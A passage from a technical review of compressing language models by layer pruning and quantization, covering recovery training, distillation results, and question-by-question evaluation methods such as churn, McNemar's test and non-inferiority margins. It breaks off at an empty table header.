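| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% | 42.6% |

All three retrained models still scored well below their originals, even though these figures are each model's highest score on the test problems during training. Wrong answers in the training data may have lowered Mistral's score, but they can't explain the shortfall for Llama and Qwen, whose training answers were mostly correct.

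This set-up was not the best for every model. With general Dolci prompts, Llama reached 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral about 18%, both higher than after training on GSM8K problems alone. Qwen did gain from the specialized training, but Shrestha and colleagues had also chosen which of its layers to remove by testing on GSM8K training problems. The results show that training on the target task doesn't guarantee recovery, but they don't establish the most that retraining could restore.

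### More data, better-chosen layers and reinforcement learning

Shrestha and colleagues also gave the pruned Qwen model larger training budgets. The table gives retention. For the last row, they kept the original budget but chose which layers to remove greedily, at each step dropping the layer whose removal lowered benchmark performance least.

| Recovery of Qwen2.5-7B with 7 layers removed | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average |
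|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% | 46.8% |
| Training all weights | 46.4% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 78.1% | 48.4% |
| About ten times the data | 53.6% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 71.5% | 48.0% |
| Original budget, layers chosen greedily | 58.1% | 32.5% | 37.4% | 82.2% | 52.5% |

Training on ten times the data raised GSM8K retention by 21 points, but losses on MBPP+ and XSUM offset that gain, so the average barely changed. Shrestha and colleagues conclude from this that too little data doesn't explain the remaining gap, although the average hides the improvement on GSM8K. Choosing better layers with the greedy method helped GSM8K slightly more than the extra data did, but the method didn't help Llama or Mistral, so it isn't a general solution.

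Reinforcement learning after the usual recovery improved maths scores further. Shrestha and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers to GSM8K problems, which raised Qwen's retention from 33% to 42% and Mistral's from 40% to about 61%. They describe the additional recovery as limited, which fits Qwen better than Mistral. Mistral's score held steady up to 1,500 training steps and then fell sharply, so a developer would have to know when to stop training.

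### Removing fewer layers

Removing fewer layers leaves less to restore but also saves less computation. The table shows Llama's retention after the same recovery training, again with layers selected by Block Influence. Speed is relative to the original model.

| Layers removed, of 32 | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 56% | 96% | 1.13× |
| 6 | 82% | 66% | 53% | 79% | 1.23× |
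| 8 | 76% | 63% | 39% | 75% | 1.30× |

A maths test alone would miss the serious damage that removing layers can do to programming ability. With only three layers removed, Llama kept nearly all of its GSM8K score but little more than half of its MBPP+ score. After greedy removal of three layers, Qwen kept 90% of its GSM8K score but only 42% of its MBPP+ score.

### Fine-tuning models that reason at length

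Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning restores the gains that reasoning models get from longer thinking. They used either 1,000 or 10,000 problems with worked reasoning from other models. Training all the weights on the larger set worked best. It substantially improved Qwen3-8B with two or three layers missing, but the model still scored far below the original, and the gap grew as both got more thinking tokens. With one layer missing, the improvements were small and inconsistent.

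After fine-tuning, word-for-word loops almost disappeared, and no version looped in more than 3% of its answers. But answers without loops could still be wrong. On one AIME problem, s1.1-7B with one layer missing had found the right prime, 17, and then looped. The fine-tuned version finished its solution but chose 11 as the prime and gave 5 as the final answer instead of 110.

Wang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning mostly failed to restore self-checking, but their counts support this for only one of the three behaviours. The table shows the average number of times each behaviour appears in an AIME solution by s1.1-7B, along with the range across six pruned versions of the model.

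| Behaviour | Original | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 2.2 | 0.0–0.9 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Going back to revise a step | 2.1 | 0.5–1.7 | 1.8–2.8 |
| Setting a subgoal | 5.0 | 0.2–4.2 | 3.0–4.1 |

After retraining, the frequency of checking returned to within 10% of its original level or exceeded it in all six versions, and backtracking exceeded its original level in four. Only subgoal setting stayed below its original level in all six. Accuracy did not recover along with these behaviors, so the model may have relearned phrases such as "let me check" without catching its mistakes.

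The results also depended heavily on the learning rate. When Wang and colleagues trained small added matrices on the 1,000 examples, Qwen3-8B with two layers removed in reverse order scored from 20% to 57% on AIME. The best score was close to the 60% that the version with one layer removed reached, but it may be partly luck, since they chose the learning rate using the same 30 problems. The versions pruned with ShortGPT and LaCo reached at most 20% and 17%.

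The training data may also have limited recovery. With one layer removed by ShortGPT, Qwen3-8B scored 43% on AIME at the lowest learning rate but only 13% to 17% at the two highest. Training on other models' reasoning may have weakened abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues did not try retraining on self-generated responses, and they leave open whether retraining on a much larger scale would work.

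### Minitron and retraining on 94 billion tokens

Nvidia's Minitron method offers a test at that scale. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) made two models of 4.5 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B. The depth version lost 16 of the 32 layers, while the width version kept all 32 but made each one narrower. They then trained both by distillation on 94 billion tokens, teaching them to match the original model's whole probability distribution at each token, which carries more information than a single sampled answer. They had first fine-tuned the original on the same dataset to make it a better teacher.

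The upper rows of the table show scores after distillation, and the lower rows show scores after further alignment. This alignment consisted of fine-tuning on maths and code, then on instructions, and two rounds of training on preferred answers.

| Stage and benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Depth version | Width version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled: MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Distilled: WinoGrande | 77.3 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
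| Distilled: GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Distilled: MBPP | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| Aligned: MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Aligned: GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| Aligned: HumanEval | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| Aligned: MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |

After distillation, the depth-pruned version retained 90% of the original model's MMLU score but only 35% of its GSM8K score. Immediately after pruning, it scored 59.5% on WinoGrande, which was 35% of the original's margin over guessing. Distillation raised that share to 81%. This widened the gap in retention between WinoGrande and GSM8K to 46 points, from at most 35 points if GSM8K retention had started at zero.

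Shrestha and colleagues further trained the published depth version from this stage on self-generated responses. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which they report as 49.2% and 34.3% retention. They appear to have calculated GSM8K retention against the base Llama's score of 48.6%. Against the instruction-tuned Llama's 79.3%, retention would be 30%. The model also did not regain its ability to do simple sums, which had fallen from 58% to 13% after pruning.

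Shrestha and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence, because Minitron removed twice the share of layers and used a different selection method, data and training. Their test also leaves out the developers' alignment stages, after which the depth version's retention was 85% on GSM8K but only 59% on HumanEval. Some of the maths recovery may be specific to the kinds of problem in the fine-tuning data. The aligned comparison also does not isolate the effect of pruning, because Llama's developers aligned the 8B model differently.

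With the same number of parameters, the width version did better on maths at both stages. This fits the advice in the earlier Minitron paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), to narrow layers rather than remove them in models of up to 15 billion parameters.

### Pruned models that keep most of their reasoning

Some larger models have kept most of their reasoning after losing layers. *E³-Pruner* (2025) reduced Qwen3-32B from 32.8 to 25.0 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1 from 671 to 509 billion, and reports results after only 0.5 billion tokens of recovery training. The last row of the table averages seven tests, including two not listed here. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

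| Test | Qwen3-32B, before and after | Retention | DeepSeek-R1, before and after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.8, 96.0 | 99% | 97.2, 95.2 | 98% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.6, 71.7 | 90% | 77.9, 65.8 | 84% |
| AIME 2025 | 71.3, 64.2 | 90% | 67.1, 60.0 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.9, 60.3 | 90% | 65.4, 59.9 | 92% |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.5, 70.1 | 92% | 82.8, 79.8 | 96% |
| Average score | 78.5, 72.8 | 93% | 80.1, 74.3 | 93% |

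These are real losses, but no test score collapsed, and for Qwen the average describes the individual results fairly well. The results depended on the method as well as the model's size. An older method, Sheared-LLaMA, reduced Qwen3-32B to the same number of parameters, but the resulting model scored 49.6 on AIME 2025 and 36.0 on LiveCodeBench.

With enough training, smaller models can reason well after pruning too. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how Nvidia cut a 12-billion-parameter reasoning model to 9 billion by removing six of its 62 layers and narrowing the rest. Each layer in this design contains only one component, such as attention or a feed-forward network, so the six layers are equivalent to only about three ordinary transformer layers. Nvidia reports that the smaller model stayed comparable to the original on most benchmarks. Recovery took about 136 billion tokens of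 distillation, along with reinforcement learning and preference training.

Nvidia stopped pruning at 56 layers because removing more hurt reasoning. After 6 billion tokens of distillation, average reasoning accuracy was 51.5% with 56 layers, 47.4% with 54 and 44.9% with 52. Mistral takes a related approach with its small models, pruning and distilling a larger base model in stages, then training separate instruction and reasoning versions (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Much of such a model's reasoning ability may therefore come from training after pruning.

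Liang and colleagues also had much better results when they compressed a larger model. They cut Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 to 74 billion parameters while keeping all 88 layers. After about 116 billion tokens of recovery training, the compressed model's mean score over nine benchmarks was 54.74, or 95% of the original's 57.58. Search and recovery together used 128 graphics processors for about 64 hours, far above the limit of one processor that Shrestha and colleagues set.

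The pruning method still affects how well a model performs after retraining. *ReCal* (2026) removed feed-forward neurons amounting to about 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters. It then retrained the model in two stages, first on the original model's answers and then through on-policy distillation, in which the pruned model writes its own answers and learns from the original's predictions on them. The original scored 61.4% on three years of AIME problems. Pruning with a standard version of WANDA cut this to 2.2%, and retraining raised it to 41.7%. When ReCal chose the neurons using the original model's own responses, the score was 25.7% before retraining, 45.8% after the first stage and 48.5% after the second.

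Recovery added 39.5 points to the model pruned with standard WANDA and reduced ReCal's lead from 23.5 points to 6.8. Jing and colleagues give recovery too little credit when they cite these results as evidence that improving pruning matters more than improving recovery.

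## Comparing a compressed model with its original, question by question

A benchmark score is an average over the questions in one test, so it can hide losses just as an average over tasks can. If a compressed model gets 50 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 others right that the original got wrong, the score doesn't change. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two models' answers shows these changes.

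### Broken and healed answers

Every question falls into one of four groups.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | Both right | Broken |
| **Original model wrong** | Healed | Both wrong |

For a test of N questions, two numbers summarize the changes:

net change = (healed − broken) / N

churn = (healed + broken) / N

The net change is the difference between the two scores. Churn is the share of questions whose correctness changed in either direction.

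*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts for Llama-3.1-8B and a version that its developers pruned to the 2:4 pattern and then retrained.

| | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,038 | 319 |
| Both wrong | 2,446 | 3,733 |
| Broken | 636 | 632 |
| Healed | 641 | 316 |
| Score, original and pruned | 46.4%, 46.5% | 19.0%, 12.7% |
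| Churn | 22.2% | 19.0% |

Churn is similar on the two tests, but the changes cancel out only on BIG-Bench Hard. The MATH score also understates how much changed. The pruned model retained 67% of the original's score but solved only 319 (34%) of the 951 problems that the original had solved.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced churn as a measure for compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), calling it "flips". As they dropped more of the last layers of Llama-2 13B, churn on MMLU rose almost linearly while accuracy changed only modestly. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits caused more churn when the model had to reason in writing, changing whether the answer was correct on 12% to 30% of GSM8K questions, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA.

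### Identical scores with different answers

To find out how common such cancellation is, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected per-question results that others had published. They provide 1,707 comparisons, each between one quantized model and its original on one task. Of these, 1,398 come from an archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where users had submitted quantized versions of models from 2023. The other 309 come from Red Hat's tests of its own quantized Llama 3.1 models.

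The median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of these the quantized model still got different questions right. Median churn across all 145 was 7.2%.

In the most extreme case, a quantized 7B model answered 198 questions from one MMLU subject. It missed 34 questions (17.17%) that the original model had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed. Its score stayed the same, although about a third of its answers had changed between right and wrong.

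Singh warns against treating that case as typical. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a small test, and the model belongs to the older and noisier of the two collections. The collections aren't a representative sample either, since one contains only models that people chose to submit and the other comes from a single vendor. Both cover only quantization, so the 7.2% can't be assumed to apply to models with missing layers.

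### Why gains and losses cancel

The near-balance is surprising because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer may change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute it to the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. Compression shifts these probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, which are more often wrong already. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

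Suppose the original model got 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, the compressed model would get 30 of those wrong and give different answers to 53 of the 400 that the original missed. If a third of those 53 new answers were right, it would gain about 18 correct answers, and the score would fall by only 1.2 points.

Some churn occurs even without compression. Kübler and colleagues ran the unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same settings. On MATH, 162 answers went from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right, a churn of 6.6%, while the four multiple-choice benchmarks showed no changes. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change a token in a written solution, and with it the rest of the answer. Running the original model twice therefore shows how much churn to expect without compression.

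*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured how often answers change without compression, using two models that pick one option from a fixed list. Restarting the server or changing the software, batch size or low-level code altered at most 0.92% of choices. Quantization to 4 bits altered 3.5% to 5.8%, including changes from one wrong option to another. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit model had a net loss of only six correct answers, even though 436 previously correct answers became wrong. These models write no reasoning, so the low rate of change without compression doesn't apply to long solutions.

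### McNemar's test

High churn doesn't by itself mean that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with almost the same churn. The first, which stored its weights and activations in 8 bits, turned 1,095 correct answers wrong and 1,106 wrong answers correct. The second, which kept its weights at full precision but stored the attention keys and values in 8 bits, turned 1,241 correct answers wrong and 1,042 wrong answers correct. Only the second had a clear loss, 0.79 points.

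McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such an imbalance is too large to be chance. Suppose a compressed model breaks 15 answers and heals 5 on a test of 1,000 questions. The other 980 questions don't matter for the test. If the two models were equally good, each of the 20 changed answers would be as likely to break as to heal, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For b broken and c healed answers, that chance is

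p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from b + c.

If the compressed model instead gets 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong, the score again falls by 1 point. But a fair coin has about a 20% chance of landing heads 60 or more times in 110 tosses, so this result is weak evidence of any loss. The same drop in score is weaker evidence when more answers change in both directions.

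The test also detects smaller losses than comparing two separate scores can. The standard error of the net change is about √(churn / N). Kübler and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 50% accuracy and 10% churn, treating the two scores as independent would overstate this error by a factor of about 2.2.

Pooling the questions from several benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them, just as averaging scores does. For a version with 8-bit weights, the pooled test found no evidence of a loss (p = 0.21). Kübler and colleagues also took the benchmark with the strongest sign of a loss, the science test GPQA, and simulated how often chance would produce a sign that strong on at least one of six benchmarks. This gave p = 0.014. On GPQA, the compressed model got 17 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 4 right that the original had missed. This result needs some caution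 because the 1,192 GPQA questions come from three overlapping sets, so the same question may count more than once.

### Ruling out a loss that matters

A small test can miss a large loss, so a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that compression did no harm, though developers often treat it as proof. Suppose that, on 30 AIME questions, a compressed model gets 4 wrong that the original got right and 1 right that the original got wrong. Its score has dropped 10 percentage points, yet McNemar's test gives p = 0.19.

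Larger tests can leave doubt too. Suppose a compressed model breaks 80 GSM8K answers and heals 70, out of 1,319. The score falls by 0.8 points, with p = 0.23. The largest loss that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

(broken − healed) / N + 1.645 × √(churn / N)

which comes to 2.3 points here. The test found no significant difference, but it didn't rule out a loss of 2 points.

A non-inferiority margin deals with this. Before running the test, the developer sets this margin, the largest acceptable loss. The compressed model passes only if its largest plausible loss is smaller than the margin. The model in the example passes with a margin of 3 points but fails with a margin of 2. An equivalence test also checks the other direction, so the compressed model must be neither much worse nor much better than the original.

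Singh calculates how many questions such a test needs. For a margin m, the formula is

n = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

With a margin of 2 points and the typical churn for each benchmark, a comparison requires 1,184 questions for GSM8K and 2,164 for MMLU. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A quarter of the GSM8K comparisons had churn high enough to require at least 3,068 questions, more than twice as many as the whole GSM8K test contains.

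Singh says that two equally good models have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test at these sample sizes. The formula gives 80% for the one-sided non-inferiority test, but only about 60% for equivalence, because the result can miss the margin on either side. Reaching 80% for equivalence would take about 1,640 questions on GSM8K and 3,000 on MMLU.

### What published claims leave out

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. One did not meet the inclusion rule. For the other 16, no margin was stated in advance and no per-question results were released for the tasks behind the claim.

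Test size was less of a problem. Singh could not assess five claims, mostly because they left out necessary figures. Ten of the other 11 used enough questions for a 2-point margin by Singh's formula, and the last used 1,838, slightly fewer than the estimated 2,010 needed. The audit shows that outsiders can't check the claims properly, but it doesn't show that any of them are false.

Singh proposes a five-part reporting standard. Developers should declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report churn next to the net change, compare the number of questions used with the number required, and release the result for every question. Singh provides tables of required sample sizes and a software package, flipeval. The method works only for answers marked right or wrong, so it covers GSM8K but not summaries with graded scores.

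### Sampling error

When a paper gives only the two scores, readers can't calculate churn, but they can estimate how precise each score is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving each score with its standard error, which expresses the chance variation in points rather than as a fraction of the score. For a score p on n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is about 1.3 points for a score of 68% on the 1,319 GSM8K questions and about 9 points for a score of 50% on 30 AIME problems, which gives the AIME score a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 68%. A fall from 68% to zero on GSM8K is far too large to be sampling error, but a difference of one or two AIME problems means very little.

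The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in some benchmarks they are not. MGSM's 2,500 maths questions, for example, are 250 problems in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for this repetition nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### What repeated samples and seeds can fix

Reasoning models usually generate tokens partly at random, so the same model scores differently from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME and AMC23, although independent answers to AIME's 30 problems should have a standard deviation of at most about 9 points. Either way, a single run on AIME is a poor basis for comparing two models.

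Averaging several runs reduces this randomness, but the benchmark still has the same number of problems. Miller works through a case in which the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Sampling two answers per problem cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. On AIME, the standard error would fall from about 9 points to no lower than about 5.

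Repeated answers help more when both models answer the same problems, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that, on the 164 HumanEval problems, comparing two separate single runs can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers to each question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

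However, repeated answers to the same question must not count as new questions. If ten runs all gave the AIME result of 4 broken answers and 1 healed answer, counting them as 40 and 10 would lower p from 0.19 to about 0.00001 without adding any information. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs for each question before comparing the averages. Similarly, Liang and colleagues' 480 attempts at AIME 2025 cover only 30 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

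A compressed model's quality also depends on which calibration text was drawn, and measuring how much requires compressing the model again with different text, not just rerunning the finished one. Singh quantized four models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, using five random draws of calibration text from the same collection. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method changed with the draw. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two methods averaged 74.3% and 73.7%, but on 17.7% of the questions one method's model was right and the other's was wrong.

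### Opposite changes in different groups

Changes can also cancel out between groups of questions. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), Wu, Semenova and colleagues tested three models under 11 compression methods. One of their tests, WinoBias, uses sentences about people in different occupations to measure how often a model prefers an answer that fits a gender stereotype.

Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 3 bits with the OmniQuant method raised this preference by about 6 points in the sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 in those about women, so the overall change was close to zero. Removing 15% of the layers with ShortGPT raised it by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women.

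The largest changes in single groups are less certain. Pruning to the 2:4 pattern lowered the preference by 53.1 points for sentences about secretaries and by 2.2 points overall. But the 95% interval for secretaries runs from 14.1 to 77.7 points, and the researchers had picked the most extreme of many groups.

Compression caused many errors on factual questions, even though standard measures suggested little damage. At mild settings, the compressed models gave wrong answers to 22% to 35% of the PopQA questions that the original models had got right.

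### Harmless churn and concentrated losses

Many of the answers that change between right and wrong after compression are to questions that the original model answers correctly only some of the time. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers. It was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. A 4-bit version differed from the original in correctness on 2,472 questions, and 2,116 of these (about 86%) were questions that the original had answered correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The other 14% deserve a closer look, especially where the original had been right in all ten runs.

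Researchers disagree about whether balanced churn matters. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like its original, and found that models with more churn also wrote worse answers in conversation. Kübler and colleagues reply that churn occurs even when nobody has changed the model, so no fixed amount of it proves damage. Whether churn matters depends partly on how the model is used. Someone who needs one correct answer may not care which questions changed, but a company that has already checked the original model's answers would have to check them again.

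Losses concentrated in one kind of problem are more serious, and the overall counts can hide them. Suppose a test has 800 one-step problems and 200 that need several steps, and compression has these effects:

| Problems | Broken | Healed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 one-step | 10 | 50 | +5 points |
| 200 multi-step | 45 | 5 | −20 points |
| All 1,000 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The score is unchanged, McNemar's test on all the questions shows no significant difference, and the churn of 11% is ordinary for a quantized model. But on the multi-step problems alone, an imbalance of 45 to 5 would almost never occur by chance.

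For chain-of-thought reasoning, it makes sense to group the questions by the length of the original model's solution. On MATH-500, for example, Jing and colleagues' pruned model lost accuracy only on problems that needed longer reasoning. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they try 20 unrelated ways of grouping the questions on a model that compression hasn't harmed, they can expect about one to show a "significant" loss at the 5% level.

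## Choosing the tests and reporting the results

Developers should decide what would count as failure before they see a compressed model's scores, because afterward they can easily find a reason why a task on which the model's performance collapsed doesn't matter.

### A minimum for each use

Test selection should start with a list of what the model will do, rather than with benchmarks. A customer-service assistant might sort messages into categories, answer short questions about a document and calculate refunds. Each use needs its own minimum retention because a wrong answer does more harm in some uses than in others.

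A rough minimum follows from three numbers. Suppose the original model succeeds on a share p of requests, a failure costs c, and compression saves s per request. If the compressed model has retention r, it fails on an extra p(1 − r) of requests. Compression pays only if those failures cost less than it saves, which means r must be at least

1 − s / (p × c)

With p = 80% and a saving of $0.002 per request, the minimum depends heavily on the cost of a failure.

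| Cost of one failure | Minimum retention | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (the user asks again) | 75% | 20 points |
| $0.10 (an employee steps in) | 97.5% | 2 points |
| $1.00 (a wrong refund goes out) | 99.75% | 0.2 points |

The acceptable loss also determines how many questions the test needs. For an acceptable loss of 2 points, Singh's tables list 681 questions for BIG-Bench Hard, 749 for the science test GPQA and 1,184 for GSM8K. Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many, because fewer of its answers changed between right and wrong after compression. HumanEval and MBPP aren't in the tables, so developers first have to measure how often answers change between right and wrong from their own original model to the compressed one.

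Some losses are too small to rule out with a test. Ruling out a loss of 0.2 points on problems like GSM8K's would take about 118,000 questions. In that case, it makes more sense to keep the original model for refunds than to run a test that can't rule out the loss. Even MATH-500 can only rule out losses of about 4 points or more, given the typical churn Singh found on competition maths.

Developers should also decide in advance what to do if the result is inconclusive, as it was in about 70% of Singh's 1,707 comparisons. In those cases, the test could neither confirm that the two models were within 2 points of each other nor detect a difference. Singh advises adding questions, widening the margin and saying so, or reporting the difference without calling the models equivalent.

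### Tasks that separate the causes

A low score on one benchmark doesn't show what went wrong. A set of related tests can narrow it down.

| Test | How to score it | What a large loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with options | Likelihood | The model can't tell right answers from wrong ones |
| The same questions without options | Short written answer | It can pick an answer but not produce it |
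| Short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6 | First token only | It calculates badly |
| GSM8K | Final number of a short solution | It can't plan or combine a few steps |
| MATH-500 and a recent AIME | Final answer of a long solution | Small errors add up, or it never finishes |
| HumanEval or MBPP | Running the code | It writes invalid or incorrect programs |
| XSUM (news summaries) | Comparison with a reference, plus reading a sample | Its writing is damaged in general |

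The first two rows follow Wen and colleagues' comparison, which uses only questions that the original model answers correctly in both formats. Across all the questions in their tests, the likelihood scores fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, which alone would have caused little concern.

The sums need single-digit answers so that one token decides the result. For code, the error messages are worth keeping. Shrestha and colleagues used them to separate unbalanced brackets and undefined variables from other invalid syntax, and this sorting takes no extra computation.

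XSUM is a control because it requires reading several sentences and writing a little, but not much reasoning. If a model's GSM8K score collapses while its XSUM score holds up, damage to its ability to write is an unlikely explanation. The XSUM score can also collapse while the GSM8K score holds up, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B without two of its layers, so a low XSUM score doesn't prove that reasoning has failed.

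Benchmarks only approximate a model's intended uses. A hundred real requests with checked answers are worth adding to the tests, though they are too few to measure small losses.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Before compressing a model, developers should run the original on every test and drop any test where it scores near zero or near guessing, because compression can't lower those scores much further.

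A test on which the original model scores very high can still reveal a collapse, as when Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89% to 2% on GSM8K after losing seven layers. But it can miss milder damage. For Lotfi and colleagues' largest model, 3-bit quantization lowered the score on AIME but hardly changed it on GSM8K. GSM8K is therefore worth keeping to detect collapse, alongside a harder test on which the original model solves perhaps a third to four-fifths of the problems.

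The choice of tests depends on the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) lists scores of 92.0% on GSM8K and 95.3% on HellaSwag for GPT-4, released in 2023. It also lists 81.4% on AIME 2024 and 68.4% on GPQA for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on. In the *E³-Pruner* tests, Qwen3-32B scored 96.8% on MATH-500, 71.3% on AIME 2025 and 66.9% on LiveCodeBench. For a model of this strength, GPQA, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench still leave room to see a moderate loss, but MATH-500 leaves little. Stronger models released since then may score too high for even these tests to show such a loss.

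Tests should run the model in the mode the finished product will use, because turning thinking on or off can change the score. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored only 54.6% on GPQA with thinking off.

A recent exam also reduces the risk that the model has seen the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists reporting public benchmark scores without checking for such contamination as a common evaluation pitfall. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without a working chain of thought, so a memorized test could hide the damage it is meant to find. The best choice is an AIME held after the model's training data was collected. If exams from two years qualify, using both years doubles the number of problems to 60.

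### Settings that can distort the comparison

The original and compressed models must answer the same questions from the same input. Singh found published pairs of results in which the original and quantized models had answered entirely different questions, and compared answers only where the full prompts matched exactly.

An invisible difference in the prompt can change an answer. Da and colleagues found that lm-eval omitted the beginning-of-text marker, while their serving software added it. On one CoQA question, adding the marker changed the FlexiDepth model's first token from "Island" to the stop signal, which left the answer empty. They avoided the problem by giving every version identical tokens instead of identical text.

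The rule used to extract the final answer can affect a score more than compression does. Singh applied two extraction rules to the same GSM8K responses from an uncompressed model and got scores of 23.2% and 56.6%. Developers should save the full responses, score the original and compressed models with the same rule, and count how often extraction fails for each. If the failure rates differ, the difference in scores partly reflects how the models format their answers.

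Tests should use the same token limit as the final product. A lower limit saves compute, but it can hide how many extra tokens a compressed model needs for reasoning, as it did with Lucas and colleagues' pruned 7B model.

Sampling settings can produce equally misleading results. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), a FlexiDepth version of Llama-3.2-3B solved 2.1% of the problems in one test set with one attempt each, and 16.3% with two. A second attempt under the same settings can at most double the success rate, so the second attempt probably used different settings. Reports should give the temperature and the number of attempts next to each score.

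For layer skipping, testers also need to know whether the model skips layers while processing the prompt, while generating the answer, or both. *AdaSkip* (2025), which introduces a skipping method for long texts, tests the two phases separately. One of the older methods it compares, Unified Skipping, was designed to skip evenly spaced layers during generation only. In one set-up, using it on the prompt made prompt processing 1.22 times as fast, but the model scored 1.0 or lower on tests of answering questions about documents and learning from examples.

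A benchmark can test a layer-skipping model while it is running every layer. Da and colleagues' software turns skipping on only when it estimates that skipping will save time. Under light load, the model ran every layer during generation on GSM8K and scored 77.3%, almost the same as the original model's 77.6%. Under heavier load, with skipping on for 90% of the generation work, it scored 74.0%. Their software therefore records which layers ran, and they reject any result in which the intended skipping didn't happen.

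### Answer length, loops and speed

Sheth and colleagues measured only final-answer accuracy, but they list what a fuller evaluation would also check, including whether the solution contains all the necessary steps, whether each step follows from the one before, and what kinds of error occur. Checking every solution this way takes a lot of work, but reading 20 or 30 failures from each model is manageable.

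Other signs of damage are easy for a program to record:

- the average answer length, both for all answers and for those that finished
- the share of answers that reached the token limit
- the share that repeated themselves, with the definition of a loop
- the share that contained the right answer but never gave it as the final one

These figures help explain a low score. A better stopping rule might help if many answers already contained the right result when they hit the limit, but it won't if they never contained it.

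Speed has to be measured on real hardware, because skipping layers doesn't necessarily save time. Da and colleagues ran the published FlexiDepth model in a standard generation program. The model skipped about 8 of 32 layers but produced tokens 21.0% more slowly than the original when handling one request at a time, and 14.6% more slowly with eight. With one request, choosing which layers to skip took more time than skipping them saved. With eight, the program still had to run every layer that at least one of the requests needed.

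Their own software fixed this, but the result depends on whether the models must write the same amount. At a load just below the server's capacity, the average GSM8K request took 36.8% less time with FlexiDepth than with the original model when both had to write the same number of tokens. When each model stopped on its own, the average request took 38.2 seconds with FlexiDepth and 22.4 with the original, because FlexiDepth wrote so much more. Engineers can use the first comparison to judge the software's efficiency, but the second reflects what users experience.

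### Testing several levels of compression

A score at one compression level is a poor guide to the score at the next, because performance can drop suddenly. Sheth and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pruned with WANDA, show two such drops at different levels.

| Weights deleted | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
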